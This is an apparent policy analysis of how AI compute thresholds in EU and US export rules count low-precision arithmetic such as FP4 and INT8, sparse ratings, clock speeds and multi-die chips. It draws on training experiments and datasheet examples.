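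The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even when its training total is below the threshold, so a developer could not rely on INT8 to escape the rules altogether. But the developer would no longer automatically have to notify the Commission, which would have to learn about the model in some other way. The Commission can amend the threshold but not the definition of a floating-point operation, which is in a different article of the Act.

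Some current hardware makes the loophole less attractive. Nvidia's B300 is about 29 times slower at INT8 than at FP8, which makes it a poor choice for integer training. But AMD's MI355X runs both formats at the same speed, and chip designers could bring back fast integer arithmetic in the future.

Under the Commission's plain count, a total estimated from hardware use depends on the number format. In its example of 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is the 16-bit rating. If the developer had used FP8 at the same utilisation, the estimate for the same chips and hours would have doubled from about 6.5 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a developer training in INT8, the chip's rating would be in integer operations, which the Act's definition does not clearly include.

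Plain counting has an even larger effect on thresholds in FLOP/s. Some treaty proposals would limit a cluster to 10^20 FLOP/s. About 44,000 B300s reach that limit at FP16, 22,000 at FP8 and 7,400 at FP4. A treaty that didn't specify the format would leave room for a sixfold disagreement over how many chips a country could put in one place.

### Choosing the weights

A single score with a single threshold is equivalent to a list of speed limits, one for each length of number. With TPP, a chip reaches 4,800 when its speed in any format reaches 4,800 divided by the bit length. Other ways of weighting operations would produce other lists. The following table shows the speed at which the export rule would apply under three of them, if the 16-bit limit stayed at 300 trillion operations per second:

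| Bit length | Plain count | Weighted by length (TPP) | Weighted by length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 8 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 300 | 800 | 2,133 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

A designer who wants to keep a chip below the threshold has a different incentive under each list. Under the plain count, the chip could not run short formats any faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so they would be almost worthless and the designer would probably leave them out. Customers would then lose the savings from low precision, even in uses that don't concern the regulator.

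Squared weights roughly match the cost of building a multiplier, which falls with the square of the bit length. But they would let a chip run FP4 16 times as fast as FP16 without raising its score, four times the ratio that TPP allows. Designers would then have a reason to put most of the chip's area into 4-bit circuits. If developers learned to use those circuits well, a very powerful chip would stay below the threshold.

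A chip's TPP stays the same if its speed doubles each time the number length is halved, as happens on the A100 and B200. The weakness of TPP is that designers can lower a chip's score by slowing a single format that scores higher than the rest. Nvidia could reduce the B300's TPP from 54,000 to 36,000 by slowing FP4 to the B200's speed, with no loss at FP8. AMD could cut the MI355X's score by a third by slowing FP6 to about 6,700 trillion operations per second, without affecting customers who use FP4 or FP8. AMD would lose a selling point, however, since it advertises up to 2.2 times the FP6 speed of Nvidia's B200 servers.

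Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China with slower links between chips, which kept them outside the 2022 export rule. Nvidia would probably give up some FP4 speed as well to keep a market, if its customers did most of their work in FP8.

Regulators could instead choose one reference format, such as FP8, and ignore the rest. Chips with the same FP8 speed, including the B200 and B300, would then get the same score. But the rule would become outdated when designers moved to another format. For example, the Rubin chip is 3.9 times as fast as the B300 at FP8 but only 1.8 times as fast at FP16. A rule based on FP16, the usual training format when BIS wrote its first AI chip controls, would miss much of that improvement.

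A better option would be to publish a separate limit for each bit length, starting with the values that TPP implies and adjusting individual limits where evidence supports it. The January 2026 limit of 21,000, for example, corresponds to 2,625 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 5,250 at 4 bits. Half a B300 would reach 2,250 at 8 bits and 6,750 at 4 bits. If BIS thought that the extra FP4 speed had little value, it could raise the 4-bit limit to 7,000 without allowing chips that are faster at FP8. With a single score, BIS could allow that chip only by raising the threshold to more than 27,000, which would also allow chips 50% faster than half a B300 at FP8.

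Separate limits for each number format would take more work to maintain, and regulators would have to decide how to treat every new format. But regulators would also have to state how much they think a 4-bit operation is worth compared with an 8-bit one. TPP counts it as half, and BIS gives no reason for that ratio in its technical notes.

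## What low-precision operations are worth

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit operation, which is sound only if developers get about half as much useful work from it. Researchers can test this by training the same language model in both formats and comparing the results. The best 4-bit methods of 2026 seem to get well over half as much work from each operation as 8-bit training does, but chips deliver much less than their rated 4-bit speed during training.

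### Range, resolution and rounding

A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign and splits the rest between an exponent, which determines its range, and a fraction, which determines its resolution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares two ways of dividing 16 bits. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, so it can represent values only up to 65,504 but keeps about 3.3 decimal digits. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, so it can represent values up to 3.4 × 10^38 but keeps only about 2.4 digits. BF16 suits language models better because values in training often fall outside FP16's range.

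FP4 has two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Shared scale factors extend this range by scaling each block of numbers so that the largest is about 6. One unusually large value can then cause much smaller values in the same block to round to zero. If the largest number in a block is 60, the scale factor is 10, and every number below 2.5 in magnitude becomes zero.

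Rounding errors do little harm if they cancel out, but in FP4 they often don't. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to the uneven spacing of FP4 values. Everything between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2, although the middle of that interval is 2.125, so rounding makes these numbers smaller on average. The shrinkage builds up as each layer passes its results to the next. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained models of up to 124 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and got better results with evenly spaced 4-bit numbers, which TPP would weight the same as FP4.

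Training also changes each weight many thousands of times, by a tiny amount each time. If a number format has no values between 2 and 3, a weight of 2 that should grow by 0.001 stays at 2, however often the program repeats the step.

### How mixed-precision training works

Developers avoid the worst of these problems by using short numbers only where the model can tolerate them. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a method that uses FP4 for the three large matrix multiplications in most layers: one produces the layer's output, and the other two calculate how to adjust its inputs and weights. The chip adds up the products in a longer format, and the program keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 so that small changes can accumulate. The program also uses 16 or 32 bits for the attention calculations, which relate the words of a text to each other, and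 for about 15% of the network's matrix layers, mostly near the end.

Two further techniques limit the rounding errors. A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block so that no single one is much larger than the rest. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two nearest values, with odds that make the result correct on average. For example, 2.1 becomes 3 one time in ten and 2 otherwise.

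These safeguards are necessary at scale. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into FP4, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But the safeguards also take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a test in which a model of the same size ran 21% faster without the Hadamard transform and with the last 16-bit layers moved to FP4.

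### From FP8 to FP4

FP8 went through this process first. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used it to train its V3 model in 2024, and Nvidia partly followed DeepSeek's method for the FP8 model that it compared with FP4. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, with almost no loss of quality. One of these models scored 46.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on a trillion tokens in either format.

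These experiments usually measure quality by the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. In 2025, Nvidia tested FP4 by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, then ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The two models scored almost the same on a harder version of MMLU (62.58% and 62.62%), but the FP4 model scored about three points lower on coding.

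*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active per token) on 20 trillion tokens. To compare against BF16, Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap of less than 0.4%. This is less direct than training a second copy in BF16 from the start, and it could miss damage that a late switch to BF16 doesn't repair. Training became unstable later in the run, but switching to BF16 did not help, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause.

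Smaller studies have tried to reduce the gap or use FP4 more widely. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) compares several methods that trade quality for speed. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends FP4 to attention and the optimizer, which updates the weights.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, ending just over 1.5% | FP8 |
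| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | BF16 continuations |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.11% | BF16 |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% | BF16 |

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take far more than 1% extra training. Nvidia's 2025 paper also compared two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model. MXFP4 ended about 2.5% above the BF16 loss and NVFP4 about 1.5% above it, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. If each percentage point multiplies the training needed by 1.36, a gap of 1.5% requires 59% more training, so each FP4 operation is worth about 63% of one in the longer format. A gap of 0.4% requires 13%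 more training, so each operation is worth about 88%. This conversion is rough because it extends a single comparison to other models, but even with the largest gap in the table, 2.11%, each operation is worth about 52%.

### Scaling laws for precision

Before these experiments, theory suggested a lower value. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives a formula for the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of bits P:

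L = u(P) × A / N^α + B / D^β, with u(P) = (1 − e^(−P/γ))^(−3α)

Researchers fit the constants A, B, α, β and γ to experiments. Using fewer bits raises u(P), which affects the loss in the same way as making the model smaller. A model with N parameters at P bits performs like one with N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ parameters at full precision. The number of training operations is proportional to N × D, so each operation at P bits does (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ times as much useful work as a full-precision operation.

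The paper assumes, as TPP does, that training compute is proportional to N × D × P. Under this assumption, the value of P that gives the most useful work per bit is about 1.9 × γ.

According to the Institute for Progress, research from around that time found that 7 or 8 bits were best for training. An optimum of 7.5 bits implies that γ is about 3.9. An operation would then do 95% of the full-precision work at 16 bits, 66% at 8 bits and 26% at 4 bits, so an FP4 operation would be worth about 40% of an FP8 one. Switching from FP8 to FP4 would not be worthwhile on a chip that runs FP4 only twice as fast as FP8, such as the B200, but it would be on a B300, which runs it three times as fast.

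Later work has kept the form of this law. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats lower precision as a loss of effective parameters that shrinks as bits are added, and it counts the bits used for shared scale factors. But the losses in the newer experiments are smaller than the 2024 figures imply, because γ depends on the number format and training method. Block formats and better rounding have made 4-bit operations more valuable, so a legal weighting fitted to the 2024 evidence would already be too low for them.

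### Rated and measured speed

Nvidia rates FP4 at twice the speed of FP8 on the GB200 and three times on the GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. In its own training tests, the gain was smaller. With the 8-billion-parameter models on B200s, FP4 was only 1.2 times as fast as FP8. In a later comparison, Nvidia measured these speed-ups:

| Model | GB200 | GB300 |
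|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 1.44 | 1.73 |

The larger model gains more because it spends more of its time on matrix multiplication and less on communication between chips. Even so, utilisation on the GB300 fell from about 42% of the rated speed in FP8 to 24% in FP4.

An often-quoted figure of 1.9 includes the gain from better chips as well as the gain from a lower-precision format. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* presents it as the gain from using FP4 instead of FP8 to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. But in Nvidia's published benchmark results for that model, a gain of that size comes from comparing GB300s using FP4 with GB200s using FP8 in an earlier round.

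Some of the missing speed is a software problem. Before the chip can multiply in FP4, it has to find scale factors, round the numbers and rearrange them in memory. When Hu combined these steps with the calculations around them, each chip processed up to 37,900 tokens per second, compared with 27,600 for Nvidia's standard FP4 software and 18,800 for BF16. However, the run with the 2.11% loss gap used one of these faster methods and processed 37,200 tokens per second, while the run with the 0.87% gap processed 27,100.

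The gain can also disappear. *miniTE* (2026) tested FP4 in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Standard FP4 software was 4% slower than BF16. A rewritten version was 33% faster, but it used BF16 for the two multiplications that calculate adjustments to the model.

### Do frontier developers train in FP4?

Nvidia used 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, but the evidence on the largest AI companies is older and mostly second-hand. In December 2025, industry experts told the Institute for Progress that companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that did not support 4-bit training, while OpenAI, xAI and Meta had Nvidia chips that did. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers in training its open model GPT-OSS, but it combined them with longer numbers, so the arithmetic had to run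 on FP8 circuits.

Nvidia published its results for the 550-billion-parameter model six months later, so the experts' account may be out of date. DeepSeek has since built FP4 into the design of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model, according to *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. But DeepSeek may not have trained the model with FP4 arithmetic, since a chip can store numbers in 4 bits and multiply them in 8.

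### Inference

Developers adopted low precision earlier for inference (running a finished model) than for training. The weights no longer change, so rounding cannot erase small updates to them, and a developer can convert the model once and check the result before releasing it.

A model often loses little quality when it is converted to lower precision. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a BF16 model with its FP4 version. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 76.5% to 75.4%, and on Terminal-Bench, a test of working in a computer's command line, it fell from 24.4% to 22.1%. A few other scores rose, so some of the differences are probably noise. But not every model converts this well. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites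 research in which fully trained models lost much more quality than undertrained ones.

The gain in speed can be large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that needs eight B300s in BF16 but only four in FP4. At 50 tokens per second for each user, FP4 produced six times as much text per chip as BF16. Shorter numbers also freed memory, which let the chips serve more users at once, so the sixfold gain did not come from faster arithmetic alone.

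FP4 circuits can raise a chip's TPP, but chips without them can still get much of the benefit of 4-bit inference. The Institute for Progress distinguishes reading a user's prompt, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed, from generating the answer, which usually depends on how fast the chip can fetch data. Storing numbers in 4 bits helps with generation on any chip. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that an H200 performed the attention step faster with its record of the preceding text stored in 4 bits than with the best FP8 programs, at every size tested.

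### The true gain from a new chip

Suppose an FP4 operation does 90% of the work of an FP8 one in training. By the rough conversion from tokens, this corresponds to a loss gap of about 0.34%, close to Nvidia's result for its largest model. The following table compares two Blackwell chips with the H200, whose fastest format is FP8:

| Gain over an H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 2.3 | 2.3 |
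| Plain count in the fastest format | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| TPP | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Useful work, if FP4 reaches its full rated speed | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Useful work, with Nvidia's measured FP4 speed-ups | 2.8–2.9 | 2.7–3.5 |

The last row multiplies the gain in FP8 speed by the measured speed-up from FP4 and then by 0.9. It assumes that the speed-ups on the GB200 and GB300 also apply to the B200 and B300, and that all the chips reach the same share of their rated FP8 speed.

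If software could use the whole rated speed, the plain count would be about right and TPP would understate the B300's gain by almost half. To reflect the 90% figure, the formula would have to multiply FP4 speeds by 7.2 instead of 4, which would raise the B300's score from 54,000 to 97,200. But at today's measured speeds, TPP is much closer than the plain count. This is partly luck, because TPP gives too little weight to each FP4 operation but counts far more of them than the chip performs in practice. As software improves, TPP will increasingly understate what these chips can do.

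### The effect on estimates of national computing power

The value of FP4 also affects how much computing power exports would give China. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted exports of H200s would shrink the American lead in computing power from chips made in 2026. The lead would fall from 21 times to between 4.0 and 1.3 times without FP4, and from 49 times to between 6.7 and 2.1 times with it. The institute's text links both ranges to FP4 use, but under its method only the higher range reflects that use.

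The estimate uses the B300's FP8 speed as its unit, so a B300 counts as three units if developers can use FP4. The institute assumes that all Nvidia chips made for the United States in 2026, which are 63% of American supply, can benefit from FP4. It adds 7% for Google's chips, whose 4-bit whole-number arithmetic helps with inference but not training. Among China's chips, only smuggled Blackwells benefit, because neither Huawei's chips nor H200s can calculate in 4 bits. The institute also assumes that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on Blackwells, apart from smaller subsidies, and get 70% as much computing power.

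If an FP4 operation counted the same as an FP8 one and chips ran FP4 at their full rated speed, the Nvidia share would triple and Google's would double. That would multiply American computing power by 2.33 and raise the lead without exports from 21 times to 49. With Nvidia's measured speed-ups on the GB300 and the 90% figure, however, FP4 makes a B300 only 1.2 to 1.6 times as useful for training, and the lead would be about 23 to 28 times. With unrestricted H200 exports, full use of FP4 in training would raise the upper estimate of the lead from 4.0 times to at most 5.4.

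China's lack of 4-bit arithmetic may also be temporary. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests 4-bit training methods for Huawei's Ascend chips on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers had to simulate the 4-bit arithmetic, so they measured its accuracy but not its speed. If Huawei adds 4-bit circuits to its chips, FP4 will increase Chinese computing power as well.

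## Sparse ratings, peak ratings and testing

Besides using shorter numbers, chipmakers can raise a chip's advertised speed by counting multiplications that the chip never performs. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a chip that can locate the zeros in advance can skip those multiplications. Many datasheets therefore list a sparse rating that includes the skipped multiplications and is usually twice the dense rating.

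### How 2:4 sparsity works

Most sparse ratings refer to 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes how Nvidia built support for this pattern into the A100.

Suppose four consecutive weights in a trained model are 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.7. The developer sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero, leaving 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a 2-bit label that records its position in the group, here first and fourth. When the chip multiplies the group by four inputs, it uses the labels to select the first and fourth inputs. It performs two multiply-accumulates instead of four and gets the same result as if it had multiplied by the zeros.

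The same circuits can therefore get through twice as many weights per clock cycle. The A100's dense speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Nvidia gives it a sparse rating of 624 trillion. In sparse mode, the multipliers still perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. The sparse rating also counts the 312 trillion that the chip skips.

The pattern also saves memory, because a group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64. But only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. A group with three zeros is still stored as two values, so extra zeros bring no further gain.

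### What sparsity does to accuracy and speed

Pruning half of a model's weights, which means setting them to zero, damages the model, so developers usually have to retrain it. Mishra and colleagues trained each network normally, pruned it, and then repeated the whole training with the zeros fixed in place. This doubled the amount of training but preserved accuracy. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.1% before and 76.2% after, and the early language model BERT scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both times. Several small image networks lost one to four points until the team rearranged the weights so that pruning removed fewer large ones.

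Few developers would repeat the full training of a large language model after pruning it, and shorter retraining restores accuracy less reliably. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) tested the pattern on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. In FP8, the dense model solved 55% of 250 school maths problems, and the pruned model solved 3%. After Qin retrained a pruned copy on a billion tokens, it solved 31%. A version that other developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%, but with so few problems, its lead over the dense model could be chance.

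The speed-up is also usually well short of double. *SpenseGPT* (2026), which measured single multiplications, finds that it depends heavily on the size of the job. On a B200, the overhead of the sparse software could make sparse multiplication slower than dense when the chip handled little text at once. *CAST* (2025) measured how fast whole models generate text and found some of the largest gains. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports almost no gain on AMD's MI300A.

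| Source | Chip | Work measured | Sparse speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | three Nvidia chips | matrix layers in FP8 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Qin | H100 | reading prompts in FP8 | 1.27 |
| Qin | H100 | generating text in FP8, 64 requests at once | 1.16 |
| Qin | H100 | reading prompts in BF16 | 0.98 |
| *SpenseGPT* | B200 | single multiplications | below 1 to 2 |
| *CAST* | several configurations | generating text | 1.40–2.09 |
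| *Capability Gain* | MI300A | matrix layers | 1.06 (median) |

Developers also have an easier way to gain speed, which is to use shorter numbers. The H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion operations per second for both sparse 16-bit and dense 8-bit arithmetic. In Qin's tests on matrix layers, the sparse 16-bit version took about 35% longer than the dense 8-bit (FP8) version, and its errors were at least five times as large. Sparsity becomes attractive only when a chip has no shorter format to switch to. In 2026, the maintainers of vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used programs for running and shrinking language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

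### Sparsity in training

Training is harder to speed up because the weights keep changing, so the chip must repeatedly recompute which ones to set to zero. In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025) made the activations sparse instead of the weights. They built models whose layers turn every negative result into zero, and found that 84% to 98% of the activations in a 7-billion-parameter model became zero without pruning. Forcing the activations into the 2:4 pattern then removed only about 1% of the nonzero values. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way nearly matched a dense one, but the team simulated the sparsity and so did not measure the speed of a full training run.

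In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, a later team at Meta (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) combined sparse weights and sparse activations. They matched the quality of dense models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters by training sparsely for a period and then densely. From tests of individual multiplications, they estimated that the full runs would be 1.35 and 1.39 times as fast as dense training. The estimate for the larger model is too high. Only 10,000 of its 48,000 training steps were sparse, so even if those steps took no time, the run would be only 1.26 times as fast. At the team's figure of 2.2 times the speed per sparse step, it would be about 1.13 times as fast.

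Finishing a sparse training run with dense steps can also remove the speed benefit for users. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes an earlier method that needs dense training for about the last 17% of the run. The finished model is dense, so it produces answers no faster than one trained normally.

### Why the US rule counts only dense speed

If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the Bureau of Industry and Security bases the chip's TPP on its dense speed. An H100 therefore has a TPP of 15,824 at 16 bits, half of what its sparse rating would give.

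The best argument for this rule is that the dense rating counts arithmetic the chip can perform on any model. A sparse rating also makes comparisons between manufacturers harder. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* points out that a processor with 50 dense TOPS can also be rated at 100 sparse TOPS. If BIS used the higher figure, Nvidia could halve its chips' legal scores by removing a feature that many customers don't use.

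But leaving sparsity out treats a real gain as zero. In Qin's measurements, an H100 running a suitably retrained model processes prompts 27% faster with sparsity. With the same gain, a chip with a TPP of 4,700 would process prompts about as fast as one with a TPP of 6,000, while staying below the 4,800 threshold. Software may also make sparsity easier to use. *SlideSparse* (2026) describes a way to run a milder pattern, with two zeros in every eight weights, on 2:4 hardware. It splits each group of eight into three overlapping groups of four, so the chip performs six multiplications instead of eight. One model ran 1.33 times as fast. In a test of another model, the average score fell from 54.0% to 51.6%.

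The rule also lets designers improve sparse speed without raising a chip's score. This matters little while sparse ratings are at most double the dense ones, but a future chip might skip three of every four multiplications. BIS could keep the dense rule and add a separate limit of 9,600 on the sparse score. This would not affect ordinary 2:4 chips, because they reach 9,600 only when their dense score reaches 4,800. A chip whose sparse speed was four times its dense speed would reach the new limit at a dense score of 2,400.

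### Rubin's two FP4 ratings

Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin chip give two speeds for FP4: 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training. In the footnotes, Nvidia classes the inference speed as a "sparse specification" and the training speed as a "dense specification". Rubin's TPP, calculated from the dense figure, is 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. Using the inference figure instead would give 200,000.

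It is easy to miss whether a rating is dense or sparse. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) compared its 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion FLOP/s) with 10 for Blackwell, a fivefold gain. Ten petaflops is roughly Blackwell's dense speed, and comparing the two chips' dense speeds gives a 3.5-fold gain. By August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* listed the 50-petaflop figure as "with sparsity".

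Unlike earlier chips, Rubin can create the zeros while a model is running, a feature Nvidia calls adaptive compression or adaptive sparsity. According to Nvidia, in the attention step the chip first calculates a full table of scores in the ordinary dense way. It then compresses the table into the 2:4 pattern and does the remaining calculations on the smaller version. The output has the same form as before, so the rest of the model doesn't have to change.

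According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on an Nvidia conference talk, operators turn the feature on with a software setting, and most models need no retraining. Nvidia also showed benchmark scores close to those of dense models. This would be a large improvement on Blackwell, whose sparse FP4 mode keeps or drops numbers in pairs. A model that Qin retrained for that mode on a billion tokens solved 13% of the maths problems, compared with 46% for the dense FP4 version.

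Qin's results for attention somewhat support Nvidia's claim. Keeping only the two largest of every four attention scores often helped models find information in long texts, and it changed their maths results by −3.6 to +1.2 percentage points compared with dense low-precision arithmetic. However, on the older chips that Qin used, compressing the scores during the calculation slowed this step to about half its dense speed. Rubin has dedicated hardware for the compression. If it works as well as Nvidia says, customers will get part of the sparse speed without retraining, and the case for ignoring that speed will be weaker.

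Legally, Rubin's faster speed is better read as a speed for sparse matrices, because the chip compresses the table of attention scores before multiplying it. If the figure of 50,000 trillion operations per second counts two operations for every one performed, Rubin performs 25,000 trillion per second in this mode, fewer than in dense mode. But the table is dense when the chip starts to compress it, so BIS could argue that the faster speed is for dense matrices, which would make the TPP 200,000.

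Rubin is far above the limits on either rating. But a chip with a seventh of its speed would have a TPP of 20,000 on the dense rating and about 28,600 on the sparse one. Only the dense rating would put it under BIS's limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China.

### Chips that skip any zero

Engineers have also designed accelerators, such as *TensorDash* (2020), to exploit zeros that follow no regular pattern. The speed of such a chip depends on its data. If 84% of the values are zero, as in some layers of the model that Haziza and colleagues examined, skipping all of them could make the chip up to 6.25 times as fast. If 98% are zero, the limit is 50 times. This hardware therefore has no natural sparse rating, but its dense rating is the same for any data.

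The dense rating could also understate what the chip can do. With a dense TPP of 4,000, it could in principle match an ordinary chip rated at 25,000 on data that is 84% zeros. A more specialised chip might accept only compressed matrices and have no dense speed. BIS's note on sparsity covers chips that process both dense and sparse matrices, so it doesn't settle this case. The sensible approach would be to count the multiply-accumulates that the chip's circuits can perform each second.

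### Two misread datasheets

Even for ordinary chips, people make mistakes with the factor of two between sparse and dense ratings. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* describes the H100's dense rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s as a sparse one and halves it, which gives a TPP of 7,912, half the correct score. It lists the H20's TPP as 2,368, which is that chip's dense speed multiplied by 16, without halving it. A reader comparing the two scores would conclude that the H100 is 3.3 times as fast as the H20, when it is 6.7 times as fast.

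PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) makes the opposite mistake by telling readers to double a chip's highest speed and then multiply by the bit length. The datasheet speed already includes the formula's factor of two. For the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card rated at 660 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, this method gives twice the correct score.

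| Chip | Published method | Result | Correct calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 ÷ 2 × 16 | 7,912 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 |
| RTX 4090 | 660 × 2 × 8 | 10,560 | 660 × 8 | 5,280 |

PC Gamer's method also conflicts with the article's correct conclusion that the RTX 4090D, a slower version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia made for China, is below the 4,800 threshold. If the doubling were right, the RTX 4090D would have to be less than half as fast as the RTX 4090 to fall below the threshold.

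Neither error changes whether the H100 or the RTX 4090 is above 4,800, but halving the dense speed would change the result for other chips. The A100's score would fall to 2,496, and the B200's would fall from 36,000 to 18,000, below the limit for case-by-case review. BIS could prevent most such errors by requiring manufacturers to print the TPP on the datasheet, next to the dense speed and format they used to calculate it.

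### Clock speed, disabled units and firmware

A chip's peak speed also depends on its clock speed. Many processors have a boost clock, which they can reach when power and temperature allow, and a lower speed that they can sustain under a heavy load. A chip with 100,000 16-bit multiply-accumulate units would perform 320 trillion operations per second at a boost clock of 1.6 billion ticks per second, for a score of 5,120. At a sustained 1.4 billion ticks per second, it would perform 280 trillion and score 4,480.

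BIS requires the "maximum value theoretically possible", so an exporter is safer calculating performance from the boost clock. The result overstates the useful speed of a chip that overheats quickly, but a sustained speed would depend on the cooling system, which the buyer can replace.

Manufacturers also sell chips with some processing units disabled. BIS's definition adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and makes no exception for disabled ones, so read literally, it might include them. Nvidia's H20 suggests a narrower reading that excludes them. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 as using the GH100 processor, the same design as the H100, but its 16-bit speed is only 15% of the H100's. If every unit in that design counted, the H20 would score about as high as the H100, and Nvidia could not have relied on its score of 2,368.

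A chip's rating should depend on whether the buyer can undo the manufacturer's changes. A manufacturer can disable units permanently by altering the circuit, or it can limit their speed in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Suppose a chip could score 6,000 but its firmware holds it to 4,700. The definition refers to the theoretical maximum, which suggests a score of 6,000, but it also assumes that exporters will use the manufacturer's highest published figure, which suggests 4,700. BIS should accept the lower score only if the manufacturer can show that buyers cannot remove the limit. Otherwise, a leaked file that removes it could bring thousands of exported chips above the threshold.

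### Several dies in one package

A die is a single piece of silicon, and designers increasingly join several in one package. Rubin has two large computing dies connected by a very fast link, and software can treat them as one chip. The package has a TPP of 140,000, so each die contributes 70,000.

BIS's text mostly supports scoring the whole package. Its definition of die area includes all advanced logic dies, and its transistor limits for manufacturers apply to the "final packaged IC" (integrated circuit). But the January 2026 rule refers to connections between a chip and "other ICs on the same package", which implies that one package can contain several integrated circuits. BIS may have mainly meant memory chips, which usually sit beside the processor.

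The boundary matters because the scores of separate chips on a circuit board are not added. Two chips that score 4,000 each are below the threshold when mounted separately on a board, but putting the same two dies in one package makes the total 8,000. Stating clearly that TPP covers every processor in a package would stop a manufacturer from treating the dies as separate products.

### Independent laboratory tests

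BIS normally relies on manufacturers' published speeds, but it made an exception when it allowed case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), before any shipment to China or Macau leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must review it and the exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory also cannot own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. Still, the exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that wants more business has a reason to be lenient. But BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose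 access to case-by-case review until they name a replacement.

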